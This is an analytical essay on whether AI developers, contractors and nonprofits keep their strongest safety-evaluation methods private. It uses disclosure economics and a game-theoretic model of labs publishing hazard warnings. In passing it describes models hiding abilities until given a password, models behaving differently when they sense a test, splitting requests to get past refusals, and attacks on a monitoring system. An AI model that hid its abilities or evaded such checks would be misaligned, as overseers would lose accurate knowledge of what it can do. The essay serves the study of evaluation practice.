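# Why the Most Valuable AI Safety Evaluation Methods May Stay Private

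## What an evaluation method is and which parts of it can be kept private

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous abilities, behaves harmfully or has safeguards that fail. Developers, the companies that train the most capable models, run these tests on their own systems. Outside evaluators, which include nonprofits, companies and government institutes, test models they did not build. The results can influence whether a developer releases a model and what protections it adds, and they help governments judge how worried to be.

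Testers publish some of their methods in papers, guides and open code, and keep others private. If the private methods are generally better, anyone who judges AI risk from public tests is relying on testers' weaker methods, and will tend to underestimate what models can do and overestimate how strong their safeguards are.

### From a threat to a score

Suppose an evaluator worries that a new model could let someone with little training break into a small hospital's computers. That is too vague to test, so the evaluator narrows it to whether the model, given software with a flaw, can find the flaw and write a working attack. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), calls this narrowed target the "measurement construct". Evaluators should fix it in advance and state what it leaves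 out, which here includes choosing a victim and escaping detection, among other things.

The evaluator then writes the test items, which are 200 small programs, each with one planted flaw and a secret string that only a successful attack can reach. Scoring is automatic because the model either produces the string or doesn't. Many tests are simpler. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes a common quick technique in which the evaluator puts hundreds of questions to a model and software marks the answers. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark. A second language model often marks free-text answers, and someone has to check its marks against human ones.

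The evaluator then turns to capability elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and effort to bring out the most a model can do. When told only to find the flaw, the model solves very little. The evaluator sees from the transcripts that the model misreads the file layout and gives up early, and so rewrites the prompt. The evaluator also gives the model a command line, lets it make several attempts and keep the best, and has a second copy criticise the first. All of these are standard techniques in the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, except for the details of the rewritten prompt.

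An evaluator who tunes the prompt on the same items used for the final score will get a misleadingly high result. The International Network's guide therefore recommends three separate sets: a handful of items for first experiments, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the end. With 200 programs, the sets might contain 4, 148 and 48.

Suppose the model solves 20 of the final 48 items with the tuned setup and 4 of the same 48 with the bare instruction. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test measures and the ability a stronger method would measure. Here it is 16 items, a third of the set.

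An evaluator who wants to turn a score of 20 out of 48 into a judgment about risk still has to decide whether the planted flaws resemble those in real hospital software, whether a novice could afford that many attempts, and whether the model's safeguards would stop them. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, developers typically assess capabilities and mitigations in two stages. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail, often belongs to the second. In the hospital case, a red-teamer takes the version that customers will use, which refuses to write attacks, and tries to get one out of it anyway, perhaps by splitting the job into innocent-looking requests. The evaluator can say something like "a novice with this model could probably break into such a hospital" only after all this, and that conclusion relies on a lot of judgment.

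### Why a failure proves little

The 20 successes show that the model can do the task, provided it didn't cheat, for instance by finding a solution file left in the test environment. The 28 failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, because establishing that would require knowing about every method anybody might try. The score is therefore a lower bound on ability. A failure may come from real inability, but also from a clumsy prompt, a broken tool, too small a budget, a refusal, or a model that noticed cues that it was being tested and behaved differently.

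*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that does not report how the capability was elicited is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

This worry is practical as well as logical. *The Elicitation Game* notes numerous cases in which people drew previously hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. The paper also describes training models to hide an ability until given a password, so that elicitation techniques could be tested on an ability known to be there. Fine-tuning may not reveal everything a model can do either. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists some mundane reasons: a model may do better with inhuman strategies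 than by imitating human demonstrations, or it may need more examples than the evaluator has.

One response, proposed by the nonprofit METR (2024), is for evaluators to do some basic elicitation and then treat the remaining failures differently depending on whether a little more work would probably fix them. If ten of the 28 failures came from a mistyped file path, those ten shouldn't reassure the evaluator much. But judging which failures are easy to fix takes experience. The AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and the craft is hard to write down even for a tester who wants to share it.

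### Five things a tester or developer can withhold

"They keep their evaluations secret" can mean at least five things.

- The method. This is the procedure itself: how to build the items, which prompts and tools bring out the ability, how to score, which tricks get past a safeguard. In the hospital case it is the know-how behind the move from 4 to 20. There can be good reasons to guard it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that techniques for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share, and an attacker could presumably use them too. Publication also comes in degrees. A checklist may be public while the prompts that worked are not.
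- The test items, here the 200 programs. If they enter a model's training data, later scores may reflect memory instead of ability, a problem known as contamination. A tester can publish everything about how it works and still hold back the questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a programme on this principle, testing models on data they have not seen, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports. Secrecy of this kind protects the test and is no sign that anyone is hiding a better one.
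- The results. The evaluator may give the 20 out of 48 to the developer alone, or publish scores for some models and not others.
- The evidence behind a conclusion: transcripts, logs, incident records, internal documents. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined internal models and non-public information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). It wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but had no editorial control, in the account that Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces.
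- Access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide it into access to the model itself, information about the model, and time. Access to the model runs from black-box (send queries, read outputs) through grey-box (see some internals) to white-box (see everything, and fine-tune).

The developer alone controls access before release, and access limits what every other method can do. A public technique that requires white-box access is of no use to someone who can only send queries. Time matters as much, and Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly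 before release.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot of embedded assessment, in which outside staff work inside a developer and have access to its internal systems. Its chief executive had promised "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

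The five are easy to confuse. A company that blacks out a paragraph of a report has withheld evidence, but readers can't tell from that alone whether it also has a stronger test.

### Profitable and informative

"Valuable" also has two meanings here. A method is profitable if it brings its holder money, customers or an advantage over rivals, and informative if its result would change a careful person's estimate of the risk.

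Prompts and tools that draw out more of a model's capability can improve both a test and a product. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as multiplying training compute by five to twenty. A competitor would want to copy any prompts and tools that achieved this. This overlap between better tests and better products is probably the best reason to suspect that informative methods stay private.

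A test's commercial value can also differ from how much it reveals about danger. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that parts of today's evaluation practice grew out of efforts to market new models through coding and mathematics scores. Such scores can help sales while revealing little about danger. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes the opposite case. Someone asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a "hard mode" version of a well-known cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. EquiStamp's chief executive said that building it responsibly would require buying such flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000. The test would be highly informative, but its builder could easily lose money on it, and publishing the items would spoil them.

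Theories of disclosure are mostly based on what the holder gains, while public safety depends on what the method reveals. Evidence that companies guard profitable secrets therefore supports a claim about informative methods only to the extent that informative methods are also profitable.

### Who holds the methods

Developers have the fullest access to their own models and earn their money from them. Their internal teams carry out the assessments in their safety frameworks. Finding a danger early can save a developer from a public disaster, but finding it the week before launch mostly causes delay. Developers also lose the most if a rival copies a good elicitation technique.

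Contractors are outside evaluators or test suppliers that a developer pays. The commercial side of the field has grown quickly. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* reports that the company has $80 million in funding and millions in annual revenue. OpenAI has cited Irregular's cybersecurity evaluations in the documents it publishes with its models. Apollo Research (2026) changed from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated mission, saying that a nonprofit would struggle to meet market demand for its evaluations and research. It has investors and a product arm, and keeps some philanthropic support. Companies like these have reason to be discreet because they want repeat customers and an edge over competitors.

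Nonprofits depend on donations and reputation. METR describes its mission as discovering and publishing evidence. It takes no money from AI companies, though they give it large amounts of free model usage. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in new commitments over six months of 2026. A strong method that nobody hears about does very little for such a group's donations or reputation. The group is also vulnerable because it relies on companies for access to their private models. Companies grant this access voluntarily, the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side".

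Critics have other reasons to doubt these groups' independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces board members, staff and donors that evaluators share with one another, with industry and with effective altruism charities. In Curi's report, companies and safety officials respond that the research community has always been small and that former developer staff are well suited to the work. That response is compatible with the criticism. Shared staff would matter here mainly if they made evaluators more willing to withhold what they know, and a list of ties doesn't establish that.

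Government institutes work for officials. The purpose of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, is to equip governments with an understanding of how safe advanced AI is, and it designs and runs its own tests to do so. It could do this without publishing anything, but it has released its elicitation checklist and called for shared practices.

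### The hypothesis and its rivals

Adverse selection of public evaluations would mean that published methods are systematically weaker than the ones their holders keep private. The pattern is familiar from used cars. Owners know how good their cars are but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that suits an average car. At that price, owners of excellent cars would rather keep them and owners of bad cars are happy to sell, so the cars for sale end up worse than the ones owners keep. The motive for keeping an evaluation method private may be different, since nobody sets a price for a published method. The holder may just not want rivals to have it.

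The hypothesis is that *the stronger a method is, the less likely its holder is to publish it*. One method is stronger than another if, on the same model and with the same access and budget, it reveals more of the model's real abilities or weaknesses without raising more false alarms. Publishing a method means describing it well enough for a competent outsider with that access to run it. In symbols, $P(\text{published} \mid s)$ falls as a method's strength $s$ rises.

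One rival hypothesis is that a method's strength doesn't affect whether it is published. On this view, testers withhold methods out of habit, legal caution or lack of time to write them up, and the public ones are a fair sample of the whole. Another is that stronger methods are published more often, because a striking method wins citations, donors, recruits and influence over standards. This second hypothesis is plausible. In October 2026 METR reported that three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's internal monitoring system had turned up several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator that builds its reputation this way has good reason to show its best work, as far as the developer allows.

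Widespread secrecy would not distinguish between the three. Suppose testers hold 100 methods and publish ten of them at random. The best method would then be private nine times out of ten, even though nobody withheld it for its quality. The hypothesis requires the published methods to be weaker as a group than the unpublished ones, and the existence of one superior private method would not establish that.

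## When economic theory predicts that the best information is withheld

Economists have long asked when someone with useful information gains by hiding it, and their answers conflict. The best-known answer is that nobody hides anything under ideal conditions. Verrecchia's *Essays on Disclosure* (2001) surveyed two decades of this work and found no unifying theory, only highly stylised models that each cover a small part of the problem. Economics therefore does not make a single prediction about AI evaluation. It is more useful to find the assumption in each economic model that leads people to hide good or bad information, and then ask whether people who test AI systems are in that position. The models in this section are about harvests, patents and share prices, and the next section covers Ding's model of AI laboratories.

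### What a secret is worth to its holder

Information can be worth a great deal to one person and nothing to the community as a whole. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) shows this with a community that trades only corn. Everyone has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year if the year is good or 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims, contracts that deliver a unit of corn only in a good year or only in a bad one. A good-year claim costs 0.3 units of present corn, and a bad-year claim 0.5.

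If only one trader learns for certain that next year will be good, that trader can sell 80 bad-year claims, which will never pay out, for 40 units of corn and use the corn to buy about 133 more good-year claims. If everyone learns it at once, nobody will buy bad-year claims, the price of good-year claims rises to 0.5, and everyone ends up with the 200 units they would have had anyway. Any one trader would therefore pay a lot to be the only one with the news, but the community as a whole should pay nothing for it.

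News becomes useful to the community once people can do something with it besides trade. In Hirshleifer's example, each person can invest one unit of corn to grow 2.5 extra units in either a good year or a bad one, but not both. If everyone hears that the year will be good, they all correctly invest for a good year. If only one trader hears, that trader still invests for a bad year, because at the old prices claims to 2.5 units of bad-year corn sell for 1.25 units, while claims to the same amount of good-year corn sell for only 0.75. The trader gets rich, but the community has invested for the wrong year.

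AI safety tests resemble the investment case. If a tester finds that a model can break into small hospitals' computers, the hospitals can fix their software and the developer can add safeguards, but only if somebody tells them. The tester may gain much more or much less from knowing than they do.

In Hirshleifer's model, though, the informed trader gains more by putting everything into good-year claims and then sharing the news than by keeping quiet, because the claims rise in price as soon as it is out. This strategy turns 200 units of wealth into 333. Similarly, a security company that sells protection against an attack has a reason to publicise the attack once its product is ready.

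Selling the information is harder. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that a buyer can't tell what information is worth until the seller reveals it, and by then the buyer "has in effect acquired it without cost". Without special legal protection, a single sale can also end the seller's monopoly, because the buyer can reproduce the information for almost nothing.

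Suppose a contractor has an elicitation method that would raise the earlier hospital score from 20 programs out of 48 to 30. The developer will want to see the method before paying for it, but once it has seen the method, it has little need to pay. A confidentiality agreement helps, but the contractor would struggle to prove that the developer's better prompts came from its method. Arrow suggests that a buyer in this position might pay based on the average value of such information in the past. He concludes only that buyers will then make poor purchases, but the used-car problem also follows, because a contractor whose method is far better than average would get only an average price and might prefer to keep the method private.

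The contractor could instead run the test and sell only the result. That works better, but Arrow also noted that using information productively tends to reveal part of it. The developer's servers receive every prompt the contractor sends, and the developer's staff can read those prompts unless the contract forbids it.

*Deliberate Limits to Arbitrage* (Makarov and Plantin, 2012) studies nearly the same problem among arbitrageurs, traders who look for mispriced assets. An arbitrageur who has found more opportunities than they can afford would like to sell one to a colleague with spare money. But they have to explain the trade to sell it, and an equally skilled colleague who understands one such trade can find others like it. Arbitrageurs therefore sometimes let good opportunities go unused instead of sharing them. They are happy to talk about ideas that work only once, because there are no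 future trades to protect.

This is probably the closest match in economics to private evaluation methods. A flaw in a model's safeguards is like a single trade, and the technique for finding flaws is like the arbitrageur's method of finding trades. If the comparison holds, testers will freely report flaws that give no clue to the technique but hesitate to report those that do.

### Why silence can give people away

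An audience can also draw conclusions from silence. Milgrom (1981) showed in *Good News and Bad News* that buyers expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable, and Sanford Grossman reached a similar result the same year. If holders of information anticipate this, they all end up disclosing it, which economists call unraveling.

Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only students with 3.8 or more tell employers their grades. Employers work out that the silent students average 2.9, so those between 2.9 and 3.8 gain by disclosing theirs too. The remaining silent students average 2.45, so those above 2.45 disclose as well. This continues down to 2.0, because in any silent group with mixed grades, the students above the group's average gain by disclosing.

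The argument assumes that employers know the students have grades, that the students can prove them, and that proving them costs nothing.

Verrecchia's 1983 model drops the free disclosure. Suppose values run evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosing costs a fixed 20, either for an audit or as a proprietary cost, which is the loss a discloser suffers because rivals can use what they learn. In Smith's presentation the threshold $T$ solves

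$$T - c = E[x \mid x \le T],$$

where $c$ is the cost and the right-hand side is the average value of those who stay silent. With these numbers $T - 20 = T/2$, so $T = 40$. Holders above 40 disclose. Those below stay silent and the audience values each of them at 20, which is also what someone at exactly 40 would have left after paying to disclose.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that rivals can't use. One answer is that shareholders may not know whether a manager has any. If some managers have nothing to report, a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. With the same values from 0 to 100 and half of all managers uninformed, informed managers stay silent when their value is below about 41. The audience values every silent manager at about 41 because most of them are uninformed and average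 50, while the rest have values below 41.

Both models explain why secrecy persists, but in both, the information that stays hidden is *bad*. In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) find that managers also disclose only news that is good enough when investors have private information. If methods worked like this, testers would publish their best ones and hide the embarrassing ones, which is the opposite of adverse selection.

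One objection is that better information should cost more to disclose. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) builds this in by letting the cost of disclosure grow with the manager's informational advantage. But a rising cost is not enough to make holders publish weak information and withhold strong information. Suppose disclosure costs 30% of the information's value. The holder of the most valuable information in a silent group would keep 70% of its value by disclosing and get only about 50% by staying silent, so everyone still discloses. If the cost is 60%, everyone may stay silent instead. The strong information is not withheld selectively in either case, because the audience pays full value for what it sees, and a cost that is only a fraction of that value rises more slowly than the payment.

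### Scores and methods

A test score comes close to meeting the conditions for unraveling. A developer can announce that its model solved 20 of 48 programs, an auditor can confirm it, and rivals can't use the number to build anything. If the public knows that the developer ran the test, refusing to give the score looks bad. When the test measures a dangerous ability, a low score is good news, so developers with low scores should disclose them first, and others should follow to avoid looking worse than they are.

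However, the developer could instead truthfully publish the bare-instruction score of 4. An auditor would confirm the score, but it would still mislead the public unless they knew how little effort went into the test. The unraveling of scores therefore depends on the audience knowing a fair amount about the method.

Richardson (2001) recounts in *Discretionary Disclosure* Verrecchia's finding that, when the cost of disclosure is fixed, holders of information are more willing to disclose it the more precise it is, because withholding precise information hurts them more. Stronger tests give more precise scores, so developers should be more willing to publish those scores. This again depends on readers being able to tell which tests are strong.

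A method fits the conditions much worse than a score does. To prove that a set of prompts and tools works, its holder has to show it to someone or let them run it, and whoever has seen it can use it. A student who reveals a 3.8 average doesn't change classmates' grades, but a developer who reveals how it got from 4 to 20 lets every competitor do the same. The developer then loses the advantage of being the only one with the method, which may be most of what made it valuable. Outsiders also rarely know whether a stronger method exists, so they can't hold silence against a developer, much as in Dye's model.

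A trusted third party could check the method and vouch for its strength without publishing it. The developer could then report the method's quality much like a score, which would restore some of the pressure to disclose. But the third party would have to make specific claims, since it is easy to say in general terms that a developer's methods are good even when they are mediocre.

### Small inventions and large ones

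*Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) comes closest to predicting that the best information stays private. In its model, two firms compete, and one has invented a cheaper way to make a product. Only the inventor knows how much cheaper. It decides whether to patent the process and how much of its know-how to disclose, and it can disclose less than it has but not more. The rival sees the disclosure and decides whether to copy it. If the process is patented, the rival may have to pay damages for copying. Then both firms choose how much to produce.

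Disclosure hurts the innovator because it lowers the rival's costs. It also helps the innovator, because a rival that believes it faces a very efficient competitor will produce less. The disclosure is convincing because only a firm with low costs can reveal how to achieve them.

When patents are weak, the size of an invention determines whether the innovator patents it and how much to disclose. Copying a small invention isn't worth the risk of a lawsuit, so the innovator patents it and discloses everything. A medium-sized one is worth copying, so the innovator patents it but discloses only part, in effect licensing that part to the rival in exchange for expected damages. If the invention is large, the innovator gives up the patent and the damages, discloses a smaller share and relies mainly on secrecy. Giving up the damages signals a big advantage, since only a firm with one can afford to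 do so.

Some numbers make this easier to see. Suppose the old process costs 50 per unit, customers stop buying altogether at a price of 100, and a copier can expect to pay a tenth of its revenue in damages. Anton and Yao's formulas then give the following:

| New cost per unit | Saving | Saving the rival could copy | Share disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 3 | 3 | all |
| 35 | 15 | about 10 | about two-thirds |
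| 10 | 40 | about 14 | about a third |

The largest inventor here reveals the most in absolute terms, but it also keeps 26 units of savings secret.

In this equilibrium the rival can also work out from the disclosure exactly how good the innovator's process is. It just can't reproduce it. Carried over to AI, this would mean that outsiders know roughly how much stronger the private methods are, which would be a much milder problem than having no idea. But the inference depends on outsiders understanding the holder's incentives very well, and I would be surprised—

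given how much guesswork that involves—if many readers of evaluation reports could manage it.

Anton and Yao offer the Ford Motor Company as a real example. Between 1913 and 1915, Ford let journalists write at length about its new, unpatented moving assembly line, and one series of articles became a 440-page book. The articles left out much of what it took to make the system work. Anton and Yao suggest that Ford may have wanted competitors to see that its costs were extremely low and that they would lose money by competing with it directly. *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023) credits their model with explaining why firms patent only a fraction of their inventions and typically regard secrecy as more effective protection than patents.

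In Anton and Yao's model, firms switch to secrecy for large inventions only when expected damages are below a third of the copier's revenue. Testers probably meet that condition, since a prompting technique is hard to patent and copying it is hard to detect. The model's assumption about competition is a bigger worry. Its firms compete by choosing quantities, so a rival that learns of a strong competitor cuts its output. Smith's lecture covers work by Masako Darrough in which firms compete on price. There, a rival that learns of a competitor's low costs cuts its own prices, and firms prefer to reveal nothing about costs. AI developers who learn that a competitor is ahead might well speed up instead of cutting back. In that case, the main reward for disclosure in Anton and Yao's model disappears, and even small advances might stay private.

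### When informed people share

Goldstein, Xiong and Yang (2025), in *Information sharing in financial markets*, find that the less informed investor shares information and the better informed one never does. The reason is specific to trading, so the finding doesn't directly support the idea that the public gets the worse information.

In the basic model, one investor knows exactly what an asset is worth and the other has only a noisy estimate. When the estimate is too high, the less informed investor buys too much and pushes the price up. If the better informed investor has seen the estimate, they recognise the mistake and sell, which holds the price down. The less informed investor then gets a better price and can trade more boldly. In one numerical case, Goldstein and colleagues calculate that sharing the estimate raises the less informed investor's profit by 32.7% and lowers the better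 informed investor's by 4.1%. The better informed investor would earn more if they could ignore the estimate, but once they have seen it, they have an incentive to trade on it.

When both investors have imperfect information, the one with less precise information shares it only if the other's is much more precise. If the less informed investor's precision is 1 on the model's scale, the other's must be at least 4, or neither shares.

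Evaluators don't usually profit when a better-informed rival bets against their mistakes, so this mechanism gives little reason to expect weak methods to be public. But part of the result may still apply to evaluations. Sharing makes market prices more accurate, even though the shared information is the worse of the two. Publishing weak methods can likewise improve public knowledge while the best ones stay private.

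In other models, well-informed people give information away. In *Rational Information Leakage*, an insider tells outside traders something about an asset's value. This reduces the insider's advantage in knowing the value, but helps them predict the price at which trades will go through. With enough other informed traders in the market, the second effect is larger and the insider gains by leaking. Goldstein and colleagues also describe earlier work in which traders who have bet on a price fall reveal what they know so that the price falls sooner, and a model by Jeremy Stein in which people share ideas because the listener may improve them and pass them back.

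Stein's idea seems the most relevant to AI testing. A researcher who publishes an unfinished elicitation technique may get a better version back within months. This is most valuable when the technique is promising and others can extend it, so the reward for publishing can grow with the quality of the work.

### The publication threshold

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose testers hold many methods whose private values $v$ are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Publishing a method destroys 60% of its value to the holder, because rivals can now use it, and earns the holder a reputation gain worth 30. The holder publishes when

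$$30 > 0.6v,$$

which means when $v$ is below 50. Published methods average 25 and withheld ones average 75. This is adverse selection, and nobody had to intend it. Each holder just compared a fixed reward with a loss that grows with the method's value.

Now suppose the reputation gain depends on the method's value and equals $0.8v - 5$. The holder publishes when $0.8v - 5 > 0.6v$, or when $v$ is above 25. Published methods now have an average value of 62.5, and withheld ones 12.5. Publication still destroys 60% of a method's value, but the holder now publishes the most valuable methods instead of withholding them.

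The direction depends on whether the reward for publishing rises faster with a method's value than the loss does. In the first case, an extra point of value adds nothing to the reward and 0.6 to the loss. In the second, it adds 0.8 to the reward. This is also why the simple disclosure models predict that people disclose good news, because the audiences in those models recognise quality and reward it in full.

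A flat reward leads holders to publish selectively only if it exceeds the loss from publishing some methods but not others. A reward of 70 would exceed even the largest possible loss, which is 60, so holders would publish everything. With no reward, they would keep everything private.

Rewards may also stop growing once a method's value passes some point, perhaps because readers can tell a good method from a poor one but not from an excellent one. If the gain is $0.8v - 5$ up to a value of 60 and stays at 43 above that, holders publish methods worth between 25 and about 72 and withhold both the worst and the best. Smith describes a similar result by Alfred Wagenhofer, in which a firm facing a potential opponent discloses only moderate values. In the AI example, the published methods average about 48 and the withheld ones about 51, so comparing averages would show almost no difference even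 though all the best methods are private.

These results are about private value, but the safety question is about strength, which may differ. If each extra point of private value comes with only 0.4 extra points of strength on average, the 50-point gap in value in the first case becomes a 20-point gap in strength. If value and strength are unrelated, the gap in strength disappears, even if everyone keeps valuable methods secret.

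### A developer, a contractor and a nonprofit

The slopes for real testers have to be guesses based on their incentives, but the guesses come out quite differently for different holders.

A developer's loss from publishing an elicitation method probably rises steeply with the method's quality, since rivals could use it to improve their own products. A stronger public method also lets outsiders find more problems in the developer's own models. In return, the developer mostly gains a reputation for taking safety seriously, and it can get much of that by publishing a respectable method instead of its best one. Adverse selection therefore seems most likely with developers' elicitation methods.

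Developers may have less reason to withhold methods that have no use in a product. A test for whether a model hides its intentions from its overseers might help a rival very little, and other companies might adopt it as a standard if its developer published it. The developer then loses little more by publishing a stronger version than a weaker one, so it may well publish its strongest. A developer's published methods could therefore be weaker for dangerous capabilities than for other things.

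A contractor sells its methods or the results of using them, so publishing the best one could cost it a large part of its income. But it also faces Arrow's problem, because developers won't pay much for skills they can't judge, so it has to show them something. Anton and Yao's partial disclosure seems the natural outcome. They mention that chemical companies sometimes license an early version of a process and reserve the later one for themselves. A contractor could similarly publish older methods to win new contracts. Its published methods might be quite good but still consistently weaker than the ones it uses for clients.

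The reward for publishing is harder to predict for a contractor than for a developer. If customers are expert enough to recognise an excellent method, publishing one could bring in enough work to outweigh the loss from disclosing it, especially if the contractor can invent new methods faster than others copy old ones. A contractor with one very good technique and nothing to follow it has much more reason to keep it private.

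A nonprofit funded by grants loses little when others copy its methods, and may even gain, since its donors are partly paying for those methods to be widely used. Stronger methods also do more for its reputation, so the reward for publishing a method should rise faster with its strength than the loss from copying does. The nonprofit should therefore publish its best work first.

The nonprofit's dependence on developers for access could change this. If publishing a strong method embarrassed the company whose model it exposed, the company might refuse the nonprofit access to its next model. The nonprofit's loss from publishing would then grow with the method's strength, and would be greatest for the methods the public most needs. A group with several sources of access could still publish, but one that relies on a single developer might withhold the same methods the developer would, even without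 a commercial reason.

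## A model of AI laboratories deciding whether to publish a warning

If everyone gets the same reward for publishing but those who have more also lose more by it, those who have the most stay quiet. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI developers, which it calls laboratories, and adds a rival who understands their incentives. In its scenario, a lab has proof that its model is dangerous. If the lab publishes, defenders can act on the proof, but a competitor may also conclude that the lab is ahead and speed up its own research. The lab with the most valuable lead has the most to lose from that.

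### The Mythos announcement

Ding's motivating case dates from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic held the model back from general release and gave access to a group of large technology companies and other organisations so that they could find and fix flaws first. OpenAI's chief executive called this "fear-based marketing" (see also Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). Ding takes the remark to show how a competitor might naturally read a safety warning as an advertisement for a technical advance.

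Anthropic published benchmark scores alongside the warning, so rivals could see much of its progress directly. Ding's model leaves out such scores. In the model, a warning proves that the hazard exists, but the rival has to guess how much progress the lab has made.

### What each side knows and wants

Lab A has just tested its model. The hazard $r$ equals 1 if the tests produced verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, and 0 if they didn't. A's progress $t$ is $H$ if it has passed an important technical milestone and $L$ if it hasn't. Its rival, lab B, observes neither. Tests find a hazard with probability $p$. More capable models are more often dangerous, so finding a hazard is evidence of progress. A lab that finds one has passed the milestone with probability $q$, compared with a lower probability $q_0$ for a lab that doesn't.

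If A has evidence, it can publish or stay silent. Publishing gives A a benefit $b$, partly because defenders then reduce the chance of an accident that would hurt A too. It also costs A $k$ to validate the finding and remove dangerous details, where $k$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to $C$ and is independent of A's progress. If B reacts by accelerating, for instance by bringing forward a training run, A loses $K_H$ if A is advanced and a smaller amount, $K_L$, if A isn't.

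B gains $v_H$ by accelerating against an advanced lab and a smaller $v_L$ against a less advanced one. Acceleration costs B $c$, plus $h$ if the hazard is real, because rushing is then more dangerous for B as well. After a warning, B accelerates only if it believes that the chance of A being advanced is at least

$$u = \frac{c+h-v_L}{v_H-v_L}.$$

With $v_H = 10$, $v_L = 0$, $c = 3$ and $h = 2$, for example, $u$ is 0.5. The rest of the example uses these values:

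| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | Share of labs with a proven hazard that are advanced | 0.6 |
| $u$ | Belief at which B is just willing to accelerate | 0.5 |
| $K_L$, $K_H$ | A's loss if B accelerates | 2, 4 |
| $C$ | Highest cost of preparing a warning | 12 |
| $b$ | A's benefit from warning | 4, then 6 |

### How often the rival accelerates

Let $x$ be the chance that B accelerates after a warning. A lab of type $t$ gets $b - k - K_t x$ by warning and nothing by staying silent, so it warns when $k$ is at most $b - K_t x$. Since costs are spread evenly up to $C$, the share of hazards that each type reports is

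$$z_t = \frac{b - K_t x}{C}.$$

By Bayes' rule, B's belief that a lab that warns is advanced is

$$m = \frac{q z_H}{q z_H + (1-q) z_L}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 labs with proven hazards, 600 of them advanced, and $b = 4$. If B never accelerated, a third of the advanced labs and a third of the others would warn, so 60% of warnings would come from advanced labs and B would want to accelerate. If B always accelerated, an advanced lab would lose 4 by warning and gain at most 4, so no advanced lab would warn and B would have no reason to accelerate.

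B must therefore accelerate some of the time, just often enough that half of all warnings come from advanced labs:

$$0.6(4 - 4x) = 0.4(4 - 2x),$$

which gives $x = 0.5$. Advanced labs report 16.7% of their hazards and the others report 25%, or 100 warnings from each group. B accelerates after half of them. The other 800 hazards stay secret, and advanced labs hold 500 of those.

In general, when $q$ is above $u$, B accelerates with probability $b/b^\dagger$, up to a maximum of 1, where

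$$b^\dagger = K_H + \frac{(1-q)\,u\,(K_H - K_L)}{q-u}.$$

In this example, $b^\dagger$ is 8. Ding requires $C$ to exceed $b + K_H$, which keeps $b$ below 8, so B never accelerates with probability 1. If $q$ is at most $u$, B never accelerates, and both types report equally often. B also never accelerates after silence, because it wouldn't accelerate without any news, and if a warning makes acceleration more attractive, silence must make it less attractive.

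In Verrecchia's threshold model, holders disclose good news because they want the audience to think well of them. Disclosure is selective for a different reason here, because an advanced lab would rather its rival not think well of it. The public therefore hears too little from the labs that are ahead, although the published hazards are no less real or serious than the secret ones.

### Paying labs to warn

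Suppose a subsidy raises $b$ from 4 to 6. Advanced labs now report 25% of their hazards and the others 37.5%, so there are 300 warnings instead of 200. B accelerates after 75% of them, up from 50%, so accelerations rise from 100 to 225. B still believes a warning has exactly a 50% chance of coming from an advanced lab.

If B kept accelerating half the time, the subsidy would lead proportionally more advanced labs than other labs to publish warnings, and the advanced labs' share of warnings would rise to about 55%. At that share, B would always want to accelerate. B would therefore accelerate more often, which would deter enough advanced labs from publishing to bring their share back to 50%. An official who checked only whether warnings were accurate and what kind of lab sent them would see no change, even though the race had sped up.

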